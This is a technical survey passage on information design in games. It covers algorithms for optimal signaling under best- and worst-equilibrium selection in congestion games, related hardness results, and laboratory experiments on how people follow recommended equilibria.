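Zhou and colleagues study a class of games in which equilibrium selection cannot be avoided. There are *N* players and *R* resources. Each player chooses one resource from their own set of options and incurs a cost $c_r^\theta(k)$ that depends on the state θ and the number *k* of players on resource *r*. The analysis covers only pure equilibria.

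The designer's problem is the linear program from the beginning of this reference, with one variable for every possible posterior. Since there are infinitely many posteriors, an algorithm cannot list the variables. It can work instead with the dual program, which has one variable $y_\theta$ per state:

$$\max_y\ \sum_\theta p_0(\theta)\,y_\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,y_\theta\le C(p)\ \text{ for every posterior } p.$$

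The dual looks for a linear function that never exceeds the equilibrium cost and is as high as possible at the prior. Its value there is the convex envelope of the cost. To check whether a candidate *y* satisfies all the constraints, the algorithm finds the posterior that minimises

$$C(p)-\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,y_\theta.$$

The ellipsoid algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, solves the dual with polynomially many such checks, so it is efficient as long as this posterior can be found efficiently.

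The cost function makes this difficult because it can have more than one low point. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, three players choose between two resources, and there are two states. Let α be the probability of the first state. When α is below 1/2, all three players choose the first resource, at a total cost of 12 + 18α. When α is above 1/2, one of them moves to the second resource and the total is 7 + 4α. As α increases from 0 to 1, the cost rises from 12 to nearly 21, drops to 9, and then rises to 11. An algorithm that improves a starting belief in small steps could easily end up at α = 0, where the cost is 12, and miss the lower costs just above 1/2.

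### One linear program for each kind of equilibrium

The problem becomes linear if we fix what every player does. Take an action profile $a$ in which $n_r$ players use resource *r*, and consider only the posteriors at which $a$ is an equilibrium. The best of these solves

$$\begin{aligned}\min_p\quad &\sum_\theta p(\theta)\Big[\sum_r n_r\,c_r^\theta(n_r)-y_\theta\Big]\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,c_{a_i}^\theta(n_{a_i})\le\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,c_{r'}^\theta(n_{r'}+1)\end{aligned}$$

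for every player *i* and every other resource $r'$ that the player could use, with the probabilities $p(\theta)$ nonnegative and adding up to one. The constraints require that nobody gains by switching, given that a player who switches adds one to the number on the new resource. (The programs printed in the paper leave out the factor $n_r$, apparently by mistake, since the paper's definition of social cost includes it.)

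Solving this program for every profile gives the right answer but takes too long. With 20 players and three resources that everyone can use, there are $3^{20}$ profiles, or about 3.5 billion.

Zhou and colleagues reduce this number by grouping the profiles. Each group's label includes the head-count, which is the number of players on each resource. Head-counts alone are not enough, because players have different options and so different ways to deviate. The label also records, for each of the *R*(*R* − 1) ordered pairs of resources, whether a player on the first would gain by moving to the second.

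For each label, the algorithm first checks whether any equilibrium fits it. A player can use resource *r* only if *r* is one of their options and, according to the signs, they would not gain by switching to another. Under this constraint, the algorithm tries to match players to resources so that each resource gets the required number of players, which is a standard network-flow problem. If a matching exists, a linear program finds the best posterior with that label.

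With 20 players and three resources, there are 231 head-counts and 64 combinations of signs, which makes at most 14,784 labels instead of 3.5 billion profiles. In general, the running time is

$$\text{poly}\big(N,\,2^{R(R-1)}\big).$$

This is efficient for any fixed number of resources, even with many players and states. But the number of sign combinations grows very quickly with the number of resources. With ten, it is $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$.

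Under the best-equilibrium rule, Zhou and colleagues also compute the best private scheme efficiently when the number of resources is fixed. Their program tracks the probability that each player receives each recommendation together with each head-count. For the same 20 players, this takes 13,860 variables per state instead of 3.5 billion. A sampling procedure then turns these probabilities into recommendations for the whole group. The program enforces only obedience, so it does not rule out bad equilibria.

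### Where the algorithm uses the best-equilibrium rule

The program for a fixed profile ensures that the profile is an equilibrium at the posterior it finds, but not that it is the best one. Under the best-equilibrium rule, this does no harm. Any equilibrium at a posterior costs at least as much as the best one there, so no program can return a value that is too low. And one of the programs uses the best equilibrium at the best posterior, so the smallest value returned cannot be too high either. In symbols, the two minimisations can change places:

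$$\min_p\ \min_{a\in E(p)}\Big[SC(a,p)-\sum_\theta p(\theta)y_\theta\Big]=\min_a\ \min_{p:\,a\in E(p)}\Big[SC(a,p)-\sum_\theta p(\theta)y_\theta\Big].$$

The algorithm therefore never has to compute the best equilibrium at a given belief, which takes a fairly complicated algorithm of its own.

Under the worst-equilibrium rule, the inner minimum on the left becomes a maximum, and the exchange is no longer valid. Finding an equilibrium at *p* now shows only that the worst cost is at least as high as that equilibrium's cost. To show that the worst cost is low, the algorithm has to confirm that every other profile either costs no more or is not an equilibrium. The second condition is difficult for a linear program because it requires that at least one player would gain by deviating, without specifying which.

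In a small example of what can go wrong, Driver 1 can take a coast road, which always costs 1, or a bridge. Driver 2 can take the bridge or a tunnel. The bridge costs nothing if one driver takes it and 4 each if both do. The tunnel costs 2 when clear and 6 when partly blocked, and the prior probability of a blockage is 1/4.

In one equilibrium, driver 2 takes the bridge and driver 1 the coast road, for a total cost of 1. This is an equilibrium at every belief, so under the best-equilibrium rule every signaling scheme gives a total cost of 1, and the algorithm could just as well return one that reveals nothing. An equilibrium in which driver 1 takes the bridge and driver 2 the tunnel can also exist. If *q* is the probability of a blockage, the tunnel has an expected cost of 2 + 4*q*. Driver 2 has no reason to switch to the bridge as long as this is at most 4, the cost of sharing the bridge,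 so the bad equilibrium exists whenever *q* is at most 1/2.

| Policy | Best equilibrium | Worst pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | 3 |
| Full disclosure | 1 | 1.75 |
| Warning that also goes out in just under a third of clear cases | 1 | about 1.5 |

The warning raises the probability of a blockage to slightly above 1/2. Driver 2 then prefers the bridge even with driver 1 on it, so driver 1 takes the coast road. A pessimistic designer would choose this policy, but the best-equilibrium algorithm is not designed to find it.

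### Dividing the beliefs into regions

When there are few states and few resources, a designer can still compute the worst-case optimum by dividing the beliefs. This is a simple observation, not one of Zhou and colleagues' theorems. Griesbach and colleagues divide the beliefs in a similar way for parallel roads.

Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends only on comparisons between the expected costs of two resources at given head-counts. Each comparison divides the set of beliefs along a flat boundary. Together, these boundaries cut the set into regions within which the pure equilibria stay the same. The bridge example has only two regions, separated at *q* = 1/2.

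Inside a region with equilibria $E$, the designer can minimise the largest equilibrium cost with one linear program:

$$\min_{p,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\ \ge\ SC(a,p)-\sum_\theta p(\theta)y_\theta\ \text{ for every } a\in E,$$

with *p* in the region. It is enough to include one equilibrium for each head-count, because profiles with the same head-count have the same total cost. The smallest value over all regions then gives the answer that the dual needs. If the best point is on a boundary, where further equilibria may appear, the designer can approach the value from inside the region but may not reach it.

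With two states, 20 players and three resources, the comparisons produce at most 630 boundary points, and so at most 631 intervals, each with at most 231 head-counts to check. A computer could do this easily. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of states, whereas the best-equilibrium algorithm can handle many states. An efficient worst-case method for few resources and many states would need a different approach.

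If all players have the same options, the pessimist has much less to worry about. Suppose that two pure equilibria have different head-counts. Then some resource *r* has more players in the first, and some resource *s* has more in the second. Let $n$ and $n'$ be the two head-counts. Since nobody wants to switch and costs never fall as a resource gets more crowded,

$$c_r(n_r)\le c_s(n_s+1)\le c_s(n'_s)\le c_r(n'_r+1)\le c_r(n_r).$$

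The first and last terms are the same, so all of these expected costs are equal. Equilibria with different head-counts can therefore coexist only when some player is exactly indifferent. In the three-player example above, this happens only at α = 1/2, where the total can be 9 or 21. A pessimistic designer can move the belief slightly above 1/2 and lose almost nothing. Moving the belief does not help if the tie exists in every state, or if mixed equilibria are also considered.

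### Evidence from a related problem

Computer scientists have studied the difference between the two rules more thoroughly in *leader-follower games*. A leader commits to a possibly random strategy, and several followers observe it and play an equilibrium among themselves. The check in the dual program has the same form as the leader's problem, with the states as the leader's actions and the posterior as the leader's random strategy. The players' expected costs are linear in the posterior, just as the followers' expected payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities.

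If the followers play the pure equilibrium that is best for the leader, solving one linear program for each outcome of the followers' game finds the leader's optimal strategy, as Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2018) report in *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games*. This is efficient when the input lists the payoffs for every outcome. If the followers play the pure equilibrium that is worst for the leader, the problem is NP-hard with only two followers, according to *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018). With three or more followers, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a polynomial factor of the optimum unless P = NP.

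These results strongly suggest that worst-case signaling is harder in general, but they do not prove it. The leader in the hard examples can have any payoffs, while the designer in the dual program specifically minimises the players' total cost plus an adjustment for each state.

In games where each player chooses one resource, the difficulty of the leader's problem depends more on whether the players have the same options than on the selection rule. Castiglioni and colleagues solve the problem efficiently under both rules when all players have the same options and costs rise with congestion, and they prove that it is hard to approximate under both rules when the options differ.

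### A result that holds under every rule

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm is efficient only when there are few resources. They could have tried to show that this restriction is necessary by proving that the problem is hard under the best-equilibrium rule. But that proof might have depended on the rule, and the problem might still be easy under a different assumption.

They therefore define *equilibrium-oblivious* hardness, which gives the algorithm every advantage. The algorithm returns a public scheme φ, which we score at its best equilibria. The benchmark is the scheme with the lowest cost at its worst equilibria. The algorithm succeeds with factor α if

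$$C_{\text{best}}(\varphi)\ \le\ \alpha\,\min_{\varphi'}C_{\text{worst}}(\varphi').$$

The problem is obliviously hard if even this is NP-hard. Hardness under every other selection rule then follows. Let $C_s$ be the cost under some rule *s*, and suppose that an algorithm came within a factor α of the optimum under that rule. Then

$$C_{\text{best}}(\varphi)\le C_s(\varphi)\le\alpha\min_{\varphi'}C_s(\varphi')\le\alpha\min_{\varphi'}C_{\text{worst}}(\varphi'),$$

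so the algorithm would also pass the easier test.

Zhou and colleagues prove that it is obliviously NP-hard to achieve a factor of

$$1+\frac{1}{5N},$$

even if all players have the same options.

The proof turns a graph problem into a signaling problem. The graph problem is to tell apart two kinds of graph, which is NP-hard. In the first kind, nearly all the vertices can be coloured with *q* colours so that neighbours always differ and each colour covers the same number of vertices. The vertices of each colour then form a large *independent set*, which is a set of vertices with no edges between them. In the second kind, every independent set is tiny.

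The game has one resource for each vertex, plus a backup resource that always costs 1. The state is a random vertex. The resource at that vertex is good and costs $1-1/n^2$ when *n* players use it, so a lone player has cost 0. Resources at neighbouring vertices are bad and cost 3. All others cost 1. There are as many players as vertices of one colour.

In a graph of the first kind, the designer can announce the colour of the good vertex. Each resource of that colour is then equally likely to be good, and none can be bad, because vertices of the same colour are never neighbours. In every pure equilibrium, each of these resources has exactly one player, so one player finds the good resource and the total cost is *N* − 1. Because a few vertices are uncoloured, the designer can guarantee only a total cost of at most *N* − 39/40.

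In a graph of the second kind, no announcement works as well. Because a bad resource has such a high cost, a player uses a vertex only if it is more likely to be good than all its neighbours combined. Two neighbouring vertices cannot both meet this condition, so the vertices in use form an independent set, which is tiny in such a graph. Either the players crowd onto these few resources or some of them take the backup. Either way, one more player on any resource in use would gain almost nothing. This limits the total saving, so the cost is at least *N* − 31/40 in every pure equilibrium.

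The two costs differ by 1/5. An algorithm with the factor above would add less than 1/5 to the lower cost, so it could distinguish the two kinds of graph.

The theorem rules out a *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme*, an algorithm that can get as close to the optimum as desired, with a running time that grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. With 100 players, however, it rules out only coming within 0.2 percent of the benchmark, not within 2 percent. Even revealing no information comes within 2 percent in these games, because the total is always between *N* − 1 and *N*. The proof does not show whether other games are harder to approximate.

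The theorem also covers only selection rules that pick a pure equilibrium. In a graph of the first kind, after the designer announces the colour, there is a mixed equilibrium in which every player picks a resource of that colour at random. Players then collide so often that, with many players, the total is about *N* − 0.48, above the lower bound of *N* − 31/40 for the other kind of graph. If the benchmark has to allow for this equilibrium, the proof no longer separates the two cases.

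For private signals with many resources, it is an open question whether the problem can be solved efficiently, even under the best-equilibrium rule. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard even with one state and identical options, but they prove only that a key step of the usual method is NP-hard. *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2020) shows that the problem can be solved efficiently for identical players with affine costs if they agree to follow the recommendations before receiving them.

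### Two locations

With only one uncertain resource, the best equilibrium can have a form so simple that no grouping is needed. *Information Design in Spatial Resource Competition* (Yang, Iyer and Frazier, 2019) studies agents, such as ride-hailing drivers, who decide whether to move to another part of town, where the resource is either present or absent. If it is present, each of the *n* agents who move gets *F*(*n*), which falls as *n* rises. Agent *i* also pays a moving cost *r*(*i*), and staying gives 0. The designer wants to maximise the agents' total payoff.

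Number the agents from the lowest moving cost to the highest, and let *q* be their shared belief that the resource is present. Yang and colleagues prove that in the best equilibrium the first *i* agents move and the others stay, where *i* is the largest number for which

$$q\,F(i)>r(i).$$

Because no agent randomises, each public signal can be the number of agents who should move. A linear program with 2(*N* + 1) variables finds the best scheme, which needs at most two signals.

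Zhou and colleagues call their algorithm a strict generalisation, but this seems true only when there are few different moving costs. In their model, a resource costs the same for everyone who uses it, so each different moving cost would need a separate resource for staying. The algorithm's running time grows very quickly with the number of resources.

The other equilibria are less orderly. Yang and colleagues give an example with two agents, in which *F*(1) = 1, *F*(2) = 0.6 and the moving costs are 0.5 and 0.6. At a belief of 0.8, the example has three equilibria. If only the first agent moves, the total payoff is 0.3, and if only the second moves, it is 0.2. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent's expected payoff is 0. The agent with the higher moving cost moves 94 percent of the time and the other 62.5 percent, because each has to keep the other indifferent between moving and not moving.

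With a prior of 0.8, we can compare three policies.

| Policy | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium, mixed included |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.3 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Almost full disclosure | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |

Full disclosure is optimal under the best-equilibrium rule, but it leaves the second agent indifferent when the resource is certain to be present, because joining the first agent gives exactly 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The second agent may then move too, which reduces the total payoff from 0.5 to 0.1. Any doubt about the resource makes the second agent strictly prefer to stay, and the designer can create this doubt by reporting, with a small probability, that an absent resource is present. At any belief between 5/6 and certainty, the only equilibrium is for the first agent to move alone, so the pessimist can get as close to 0.4 as desired.

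Solving the linear program would not yield this correction, because the program is based on the assumption that agents always play the threshold equilibrium. A designer worried about selection would have to check the other equilibria separately.

### An algorithm for coordination games

In coordination games, the worst equilibrium has a much simpler structure, which a 2026 algorithm uses. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* turns the sequential-obedience condition of Morris and colleagues into a linear program with one variable for each pair of a state and an ordered list of agents. With ten agents, there are 9,864,101 lists per state.

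The paper then shows that sorting can replace this program in an important special case. Suppose an agent who cooperates gains

$$g_\theta+\lambda_\theta s$$

when a fraction *s* of the other agents also cooperate, with $\lambda_\theta\ge 0$. Suppose also that partial cooperation never achieves more than a proportional share of the welfare from full cooperation, and that cooperating alone pays in at least one state. The worst-case optimum then has the all-or-nothing form that Morris and colleagues found for potential games, and the designer only has to rank the states.

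An agent at a random place on a list expects half of the others to be ahead, so the average incentive in each state is $g_\theta+\lambda_\theta/2$. Sorting the |Θ| states takes a number of steps proportional to |Θ| log |Θ|. In simulations of vaccination and technology adoption, the result matched the full linear program.

The same procedure works under the best-equilibrium rule if we replace $\lambda_\theta/2$ with $\lambda_\theta$, because each agent can then expect all the others to cooperate. For example, suppose an agent loses 3 by cooperating alone and gains 1 when everyone cooperates, so that $g = -3$ and $\lambda = 4$. An optimistic designer counts this state as a gain of 1 per agent, and a pessimistic designer counts it as a loss of 1. In these games, the pessimistic designer's problem is no harder to compute than the optimistic designer's.

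## What people do when an equilibrium is recommended

A selection rule predicts how people will play, so experiments can test it. An experimenter knows the payoffs and can run the same game with and without a recommendation, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory.

Which selection rule best fits the results depends on the game. Pairs of people with the same interests nearly always follow a public recommendation to play the better equilibrium. Large groups without a recommendation tend to end up in the worst equilibrium. When one player has to accept a worse role than the other, people follow a recommendation more often than not, but far from always.

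### Groups left to themselves

The best-known failures of coordination come from the minimum-effort game. Each member of a group chooses an effort level from 1 to 7. A member's payoff rises with the lowest level chosen in the group and falls with their own level, so any effort above the minimum is wasted. Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same level is an equilibrium. Of these equilibria, the one where all choose 7 is best for everyone and the one where all choose 1 is worst.

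In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), seven groups of 14 to 16 people played this game for ten rounds. No group reached a minimum above 4, and none kept its minimum above 1 for more than three rounds. In two groups, somebody chose 1 in every round. The worst-equilibrium rule predicts this behaviour well. In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) argues that strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the others will do, seems to be the cause, and that traditional refinements of Nash equilibrium do not explain the pattern.

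A version of the game with simpler payoffs shows why group size matters. In *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2011) let people choose numbers from 1.1 to 1.7 and paid each person the lowest number chosen in their group minus half of their own number. If everyone chooses 1.7, each gets 0.85. Choosing 1.1 gives 0.55 whatever the others do, while choosing 1.7 when somebody else chooses 1.1 gives only 0.25. If the others choose either 1.1 or 1.7, choosing 1.7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all of them choose 1.7. The table shows how confident a player must be in each other member to reach that chance, assuming the others choose independently.

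| Group size | Chance that each other member must choose 1.7 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 84 percent |
| 15 | 95 percent |

In a pair, the two extreme equilibria are equally risky, since a player who deviates unilaterally from either one loses 0.30. In a group of 15, a little doubt about each member makes high effort a poor choice. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe a 2006 experiment by Roberto Weber that avoided this problem by starting with small groups, typically pairs, and adding people slowly. The resulting large groups could coordinate efficiently, so the equilibrium a group plays depends on its history as well as its size.

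The minimum-effort game is a harsh test because one cautious person can spoil the outcome for everyone, whereas a bank that needs loans from 38 percent of its investors can survive many refusals. Even so, people in two-player games often miss the better equilibrium without help. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* (Bangun, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2006) used a game in which one equilibrium was better for both players and the other was risk dominant, and most participants who received no recommendation failed to reach the better one.

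People tend to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, but not always. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports on another two-player game in which one equilibrium was both risk dominant and better for the players, but only half of the participants chose the action that led to it.

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels, reports an experiment similar to the bank example. Participants chose between a safe payment and a risky action that paid off only if enough others also took it. Some groups saw the state exactly, as public information, while in others each person received a slightly different private estimate. The theory predicts one equilibrium with private estimates and several with public information, but behaviour differed little between the two conditions. Participants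 with public information took the risky action somewhat more readily than the global-game solution implies, which moved play towards the best equilibrium, while those with private estimates stayed closer to that solution. Play was about equally predictable in both conditions, so these groups seem to have followed a rule between best-case and worst-case selection.

When players need to make different choices, they also have to work out who makes which. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had 192 people play chicken against changing opponents. Each player got 7 if both yielded and 0 if both went ahead. If only one went ahead, that player got 9 and the other got 3. The two players' payoffs total 12 in either pure equilibrium and 10.8 in the mixed one, in which each player goes ahead with probability 2/5.

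In the rounds without recommendations, the average total was also about 10.8. Both players went ahead 16 percent of the time and both yielded 34 percent of the time, compared with 16 and 36 percent in the mixed equilibrium. Behaviour was close to the mixed equilibrium in only seven of the sixteen sessions and leaned towards one of the pure equilibria in the others. On average, however, these strangers did no better than in the worst Nash equilibrium. This result supports including the mixed equilibrium in the three-road game when the drivers have no settled roles.

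### Recommending what everyone wants

The first study of recommended equilibria, *Credible assignments in coordination games* (Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992), used an easy case. Pairs played a game with three equilibria that both players ranked in the same order, and the best equilibrium also required the least trust in the other player. Before each round, the experimenters projected a message on the wall and read it aloud. When the message assigned the best equilibrium, 98 percent of pairs played it, according to Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit.

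The two-player game of Bangun and colleagues is a better test of the best-equilibrium rule because the recommended equilibrium was riskier than the alternative. With a recommendation, more than 90 percent of pairs still reached it. This result favours the best-equilibrium rule, and the experiment is also the closest to the two-firm investment game.

Players who follow advice when they have much to gain from it may not follow it when they have little to gain. A designer therefore can't assume it is safe to raise the firms' belief to just above 1/3, where each firm gains almost nothing by obeying.

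For pairs, exactly what the players know about each other's information matters surprisingly little. In Bangun and colleagues' experiment, the recommendation worked whether it was common knowledge or almost common knowledge. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013), in *You Better Play 7*, examined this in a two-player minimum-effort game with random matching. Pairs played thirteen rounds, and the experimenters gave the advice after a short learning phase. In one treatment, each player knew the advice but had no assurance that the other had received it. In another, each also knew that the other knew it. In a third, an experimenter read the advice aloud.

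Play was more efficient in all three treatments than in a control group without advice. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, players coordinated more often when each knew that the other knew the advice than when the advice was read aloud. In Rubinstein's email game, by contrast, any gap in common knowledge stops players from taking the new action.

Coordination fails more easily in larger groups. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit recruited 210 students and analysed the choices of 195 of them, who played in groups of five. After five rounds without help, most of them received a printed message telling them to choose 1.7 and explaining that everyone would earn less if anyone did otherwise. In some sessions, an experimenter also read the message aloud. Some groups stayed together throughout, while others changed after every round. The table gives the percentage of plays in which all five members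 chose 1.7.

| Message | Same group every round | New group every round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 percent | 0 percent |
| Printed | 56 percent | 8 percent |
| Printed and read aloud | 88 percent | 5 percent |

In stable groups, a member can choose a high number for a few rounds to encourage the others, accepting an early loss for later gains. A player who will not meet the same people again has no such incentive. Information design theory mostly concerns games that people play once, so the right-hand column, where the recommendation nearly always failed, is more relevant to it.

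The participants' expectations help explain the failure. After the message, about half of the people in changing groups predicted that the average choice in the session would be 1.7, which required nearly everyone to comply. In stable groups that heard the message read aloud, 83 percent predicted this for their own group. Choosing the higher number is attractive only to someone who is confident that every other member will choose it too, and many people in the changing groups lacked that confidence.

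Paying each member a bonus of 0.50 whenever all five chose 1.7 worked much better. With the bonus, 66 percent of plays in changing groups had a minimum of 1.6 or 1.7, and nobody chose 1.1. If the others choose either 1.1 or 1.7, the bonus lowers the confidence a player needs in each other member from 84 percent to about 72 percent. A designer who can only provide information can have a similar effect with a signal that makes players more optimistic about the state. In the investment game, raising the belief from 0.35 to 0.5 lets a firm tolerate a 50 percent chance of disobedience instead of 5 percent.

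Other attempts to help groups had mixed results. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann let groups of nine announce their intended numbers before each round of the original game. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit report that everyone chose 7 throughout in only one of eight sessions. In *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (Seely, van Huyck and Battalio, 2005), each member of a group of four decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Seely, van Huyck and Battalio found it difficult to get the groups to accept an assignment to the efficient outcome.

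### Recommending who gives way

In chicken, a recommendation works only if one player accepts the smaller payoff. In *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) gave participants private recommendations drawn from a correlated equilibrium that was better for the players than any equal-payoff mixture of Nash equilibria. Participants followed them about 80 percent of the time. They complied more often when they played against a computer program that always followed its own recommendation, which suggests that some refusals came from distrust of the other player. Duffy and Feltovich add that concern for the other player's payoff and mistakes also had some effect.

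Duffy and Feltovich compared four ways of drawing recommendations, with 48 people in each treatment. They announced the probabilities publicly, told each player only their own recommendation, and made clear that following it was optional. The table's benchmark is how often players would have matched their recommendations by chance if they had ignored them and played the mixed equilibrium.

| How the mediator draws recommendations | Payoff per player if both follow | Followed | Benchmark | Payoff earned |
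|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes equally likely, never both "go" | 6.33 | 73 percent | 53 percent | 5.44 |
| Coin toss between the pure equilibria | 6.00 | 67 percent | 50 percent | 5.65 |
| Both "go" a fifth of the time, otherwise a pure equilibrium | 4.80 | 54 percent | 48 percent | 5.18 |
| Both "yield" 80 percent of the time (not an equilibrium) | 6.80 | 60 percent | 58 percent | 5.35 |
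| No recommendations | – | – | – | 5.39 |

An optimistic designer would choose the first scheme over the coin toss, expecting it to add 0.94 to each player's payoff compared with giving no recommendations. It added only about 0.06. The coin toss added 0.26, compared with a predicted 0.61. The differences in payoffs between the treatments were not statistically significant, so the coin toss may not be better than the first scheme. But both schemes clearly added less than predicted, even though people followed most of the recommendations.

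The follow rates let us calculate how much a player gained on average by obeying each recommendation, given how opponents actually behaved.

| Recommendation | Gain if the opponent always follows | Gain at the observed follow rates |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes: "yield" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three outcomes: "go" | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Coin toss: "yield" | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Coin toss: "go" | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Sometimes both "go": "yield" | 3.0 | 0.4 |
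| Sometimes both "go": "go" | 0.3 | about 0 |

Under the first two schemes, obeying still gave players a higher payoff than disobeying, though the gain was usually much smaller than the theory assumes. Under the scheme that sometimes tells both players to "go", enough people disobeyed that players had no incentive to follow that recommendation.

Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, compared the coin toss and the three-outcome scheme more fairly by choosing payoffs that made both schemes equally good for players who follow them. Each player gets 14 if both yield and 2 if both go ahead. If only one goes ahead, that player gets 17 and the other gets 11. The coin toss was in effect public, because a player told to yield knew the other had been told to go ahead. The 96 participants played 20 rounds with changing opponents,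 half of them under each scheme.

People followed 78 percent of recommendations from the coin toss and 72 percent from the three-outcome scheme, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they followed "yield" significantly more often under the coin toss, at 88 percent compared with 75 percent. The incentive to follow "yield" is also stronger under the coin toss. If the other player follows their recommendation, disobeying "yield" lowers a player's payoff by 9 under the coin toss but only 3 under the three-outcome scheme.

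Players followed "go" less often than "yield" under both schemes, even though disobeying either recommendation in the three-outcome scheme lowers a player's payoff by 3 if the other player complies. Going is riskier because it can leave a player with only 2, while yielding always gives at least 11. A player told to go should obey only if the chance that the other disobeys is below 25 percent. Under the three-outcome scheme, players told to yield disobeyed 24.6 percent of the time, so "go" was barely worth following. Compliance with "go" fell from 71 percent in the first ten rounds to 60 percent in the last ten. Under the coin toss, players told to yield disobeyed only 12 percent of the time, and compliance with "go" rose from 65 to 73 percent.

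Two schemes with the same value under the best-equilibrium rule can therefore perform differently. A designer should consider what each player would lose by disobeying and how safe it is to obey if the other player does not. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in *Coordination via correlation* that a correlation device can improve on the Nash equilibria but also creates additional equilibria, which makes the coordination problem harder.

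### Advice that people resist

People do not seem easy to lead into bad equilibria, though a strict pessimist worries about all of them. Duffy and Feltovich's scheme with a payoff of 4.80 satisfies obedience, yet players followed it only slightly more often than the benchmark and earned 5.18. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio found similar resistance in a 1992 experiment. Participants did not treat the fact that an assignment was an equilibrium as enough reason to follow it when another equilibrium was better for both of them, or when the assignment treated them unequally in a symmetric game.

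In the earlier example, a regulator wants two firms to refuse a project that would benefit both. The experiments suggest that a recommendation to refuse would be much less effective than a recommendation to invest, which supports the earlier doubt about this case.

Some bad equilibria are also implausible because they depend on nobody making a mistake. In Nash's example of an unstable equilibrium, neither player gains by switching alone, but switching is better if there is any chance that the other player will switch too. Game theorists call an equilibrium *perfect* if it survives small mistakes of this kind. Brandts and MacLeod (1995), in *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play*, suggested various equilibria to participants and found that perfection helped to predict which suggestions participants followed in simple one-stage games. Payoffs outside the equilibrium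 also affected their choices. A designer who plans for the worst case might reasonably ignore equilibria that are not perfect, at least in games this simple.

Players also resist attractive advice if they gain by disobeying it. Duffy and Feltovich's fourth scheme would give each player 6.80 if both followed it, but a player told to yield does better by going ahead if the other complies. Over the 20 rounds, compliance with "yield" dropped from about 75 percent to just over 50 percent. The players were evidently not following recommendations just to please the experimenter. Advice therefore seems to have a lasting effect only if no player gains by disobeying it, though the scheme worth 4.80 shows that this condition is not enough.

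The adviser's motives also matter. Kuang, Weber and Dana (2006) studied games in which players only need to match each other's choices and receive advice from someone who does not play. The same advice was less effective when the adviser would earn money if the players followed it. The designer in the investment game, who profits when firms invest, may therefore be less persuasive than an experimenter. A planner who aims to minimise the players' own costs has an advantage if the players know that this is the aim.

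### What the experiments leave untested

In the experiments on recommended play, the recommendations contained no information about an uncertain state. These experiments therefore test whether a neutral mediator can steer players between equilibria, but an information designer must also decide what to reveal about the state. None of them tests a signaling scheme designed to perform well even in the worst equilibrium, such as a chain of private reports.

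Existing results give some reason to doubt that long chains would work. A chain requires players to respond to small differences in what others believe about others' beliefs, and the pairs who received advice did not respond to gaps in common knowledge as the theory predicts. Experiments on games solvable by repeatedly ruling out inferior choices also suggest that people carry out only a limited number of steps. A chain of two or three steps might still work, but a chain of hundreds probably would not.

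A direct test could use the two-firm investment game at a prior of 0.2. The experimenter would send a favourable public report that raises the belief to 0.35, 0.52 or 0.68. These beliefs are slightly above the thresholds for the best-equilibrium rule, risk dominance and the worst-equilibrium rule, respectively.

| Belief after the favourable report | How often Bayes' rule allows it | Expected investors if firms always follow it |
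|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 57 percent | 1.14 |
| 0.52 | 38 percent | 0.77 |
| 0.68 | 29 percent | 0.59 |

Investing is the only equilibrium choice at a belief of 0.68, so this comparison assumes that firms always invest there. The report that raises the belief to 0.35 would then yield more investment than the one that raises it to 0.68 if firms followed it more than about 51 percent of the time. To beat the middle report, firms would have to follow it at least 67 percent as often as they follow the middle one. The pairs studied by Bangun and colleagues would easily meet both thresholds if they behaved the same way at these smaller stakes. Players in changing groups of five might not, especially if the project needed everyone's support.

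### Why stress tests do not settle the question

Bank stress tests are the most prominent public signals in the literature on worst-case design. Inostroza and Pavan cite three empirical studies of the information the tests provide, all of which measure how markets reacted to the results.

Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino (2014) studied the 2009 stress test of the 19 largest US bank holding companies. They found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need more capital, but learned something from how much each one needed. Banks with larger shortfalls than expected had worse stock returns. Giovanni Petrella and Andrea Resti (2013) concluded that the 2011 European test also gave investors valuable information. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner (2017) examined the Federal Reserve's later tests. They measured the size of price movements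 in either direction, since rises and falls can cancel out in an average. They found larger movements and more trading around the disclosures, especially for riskier and more indebted banks.

These reactions show that information reached the market, but they seldom show which equilibrium investors would have played without the test, and the test's value depends on that equilibrium.

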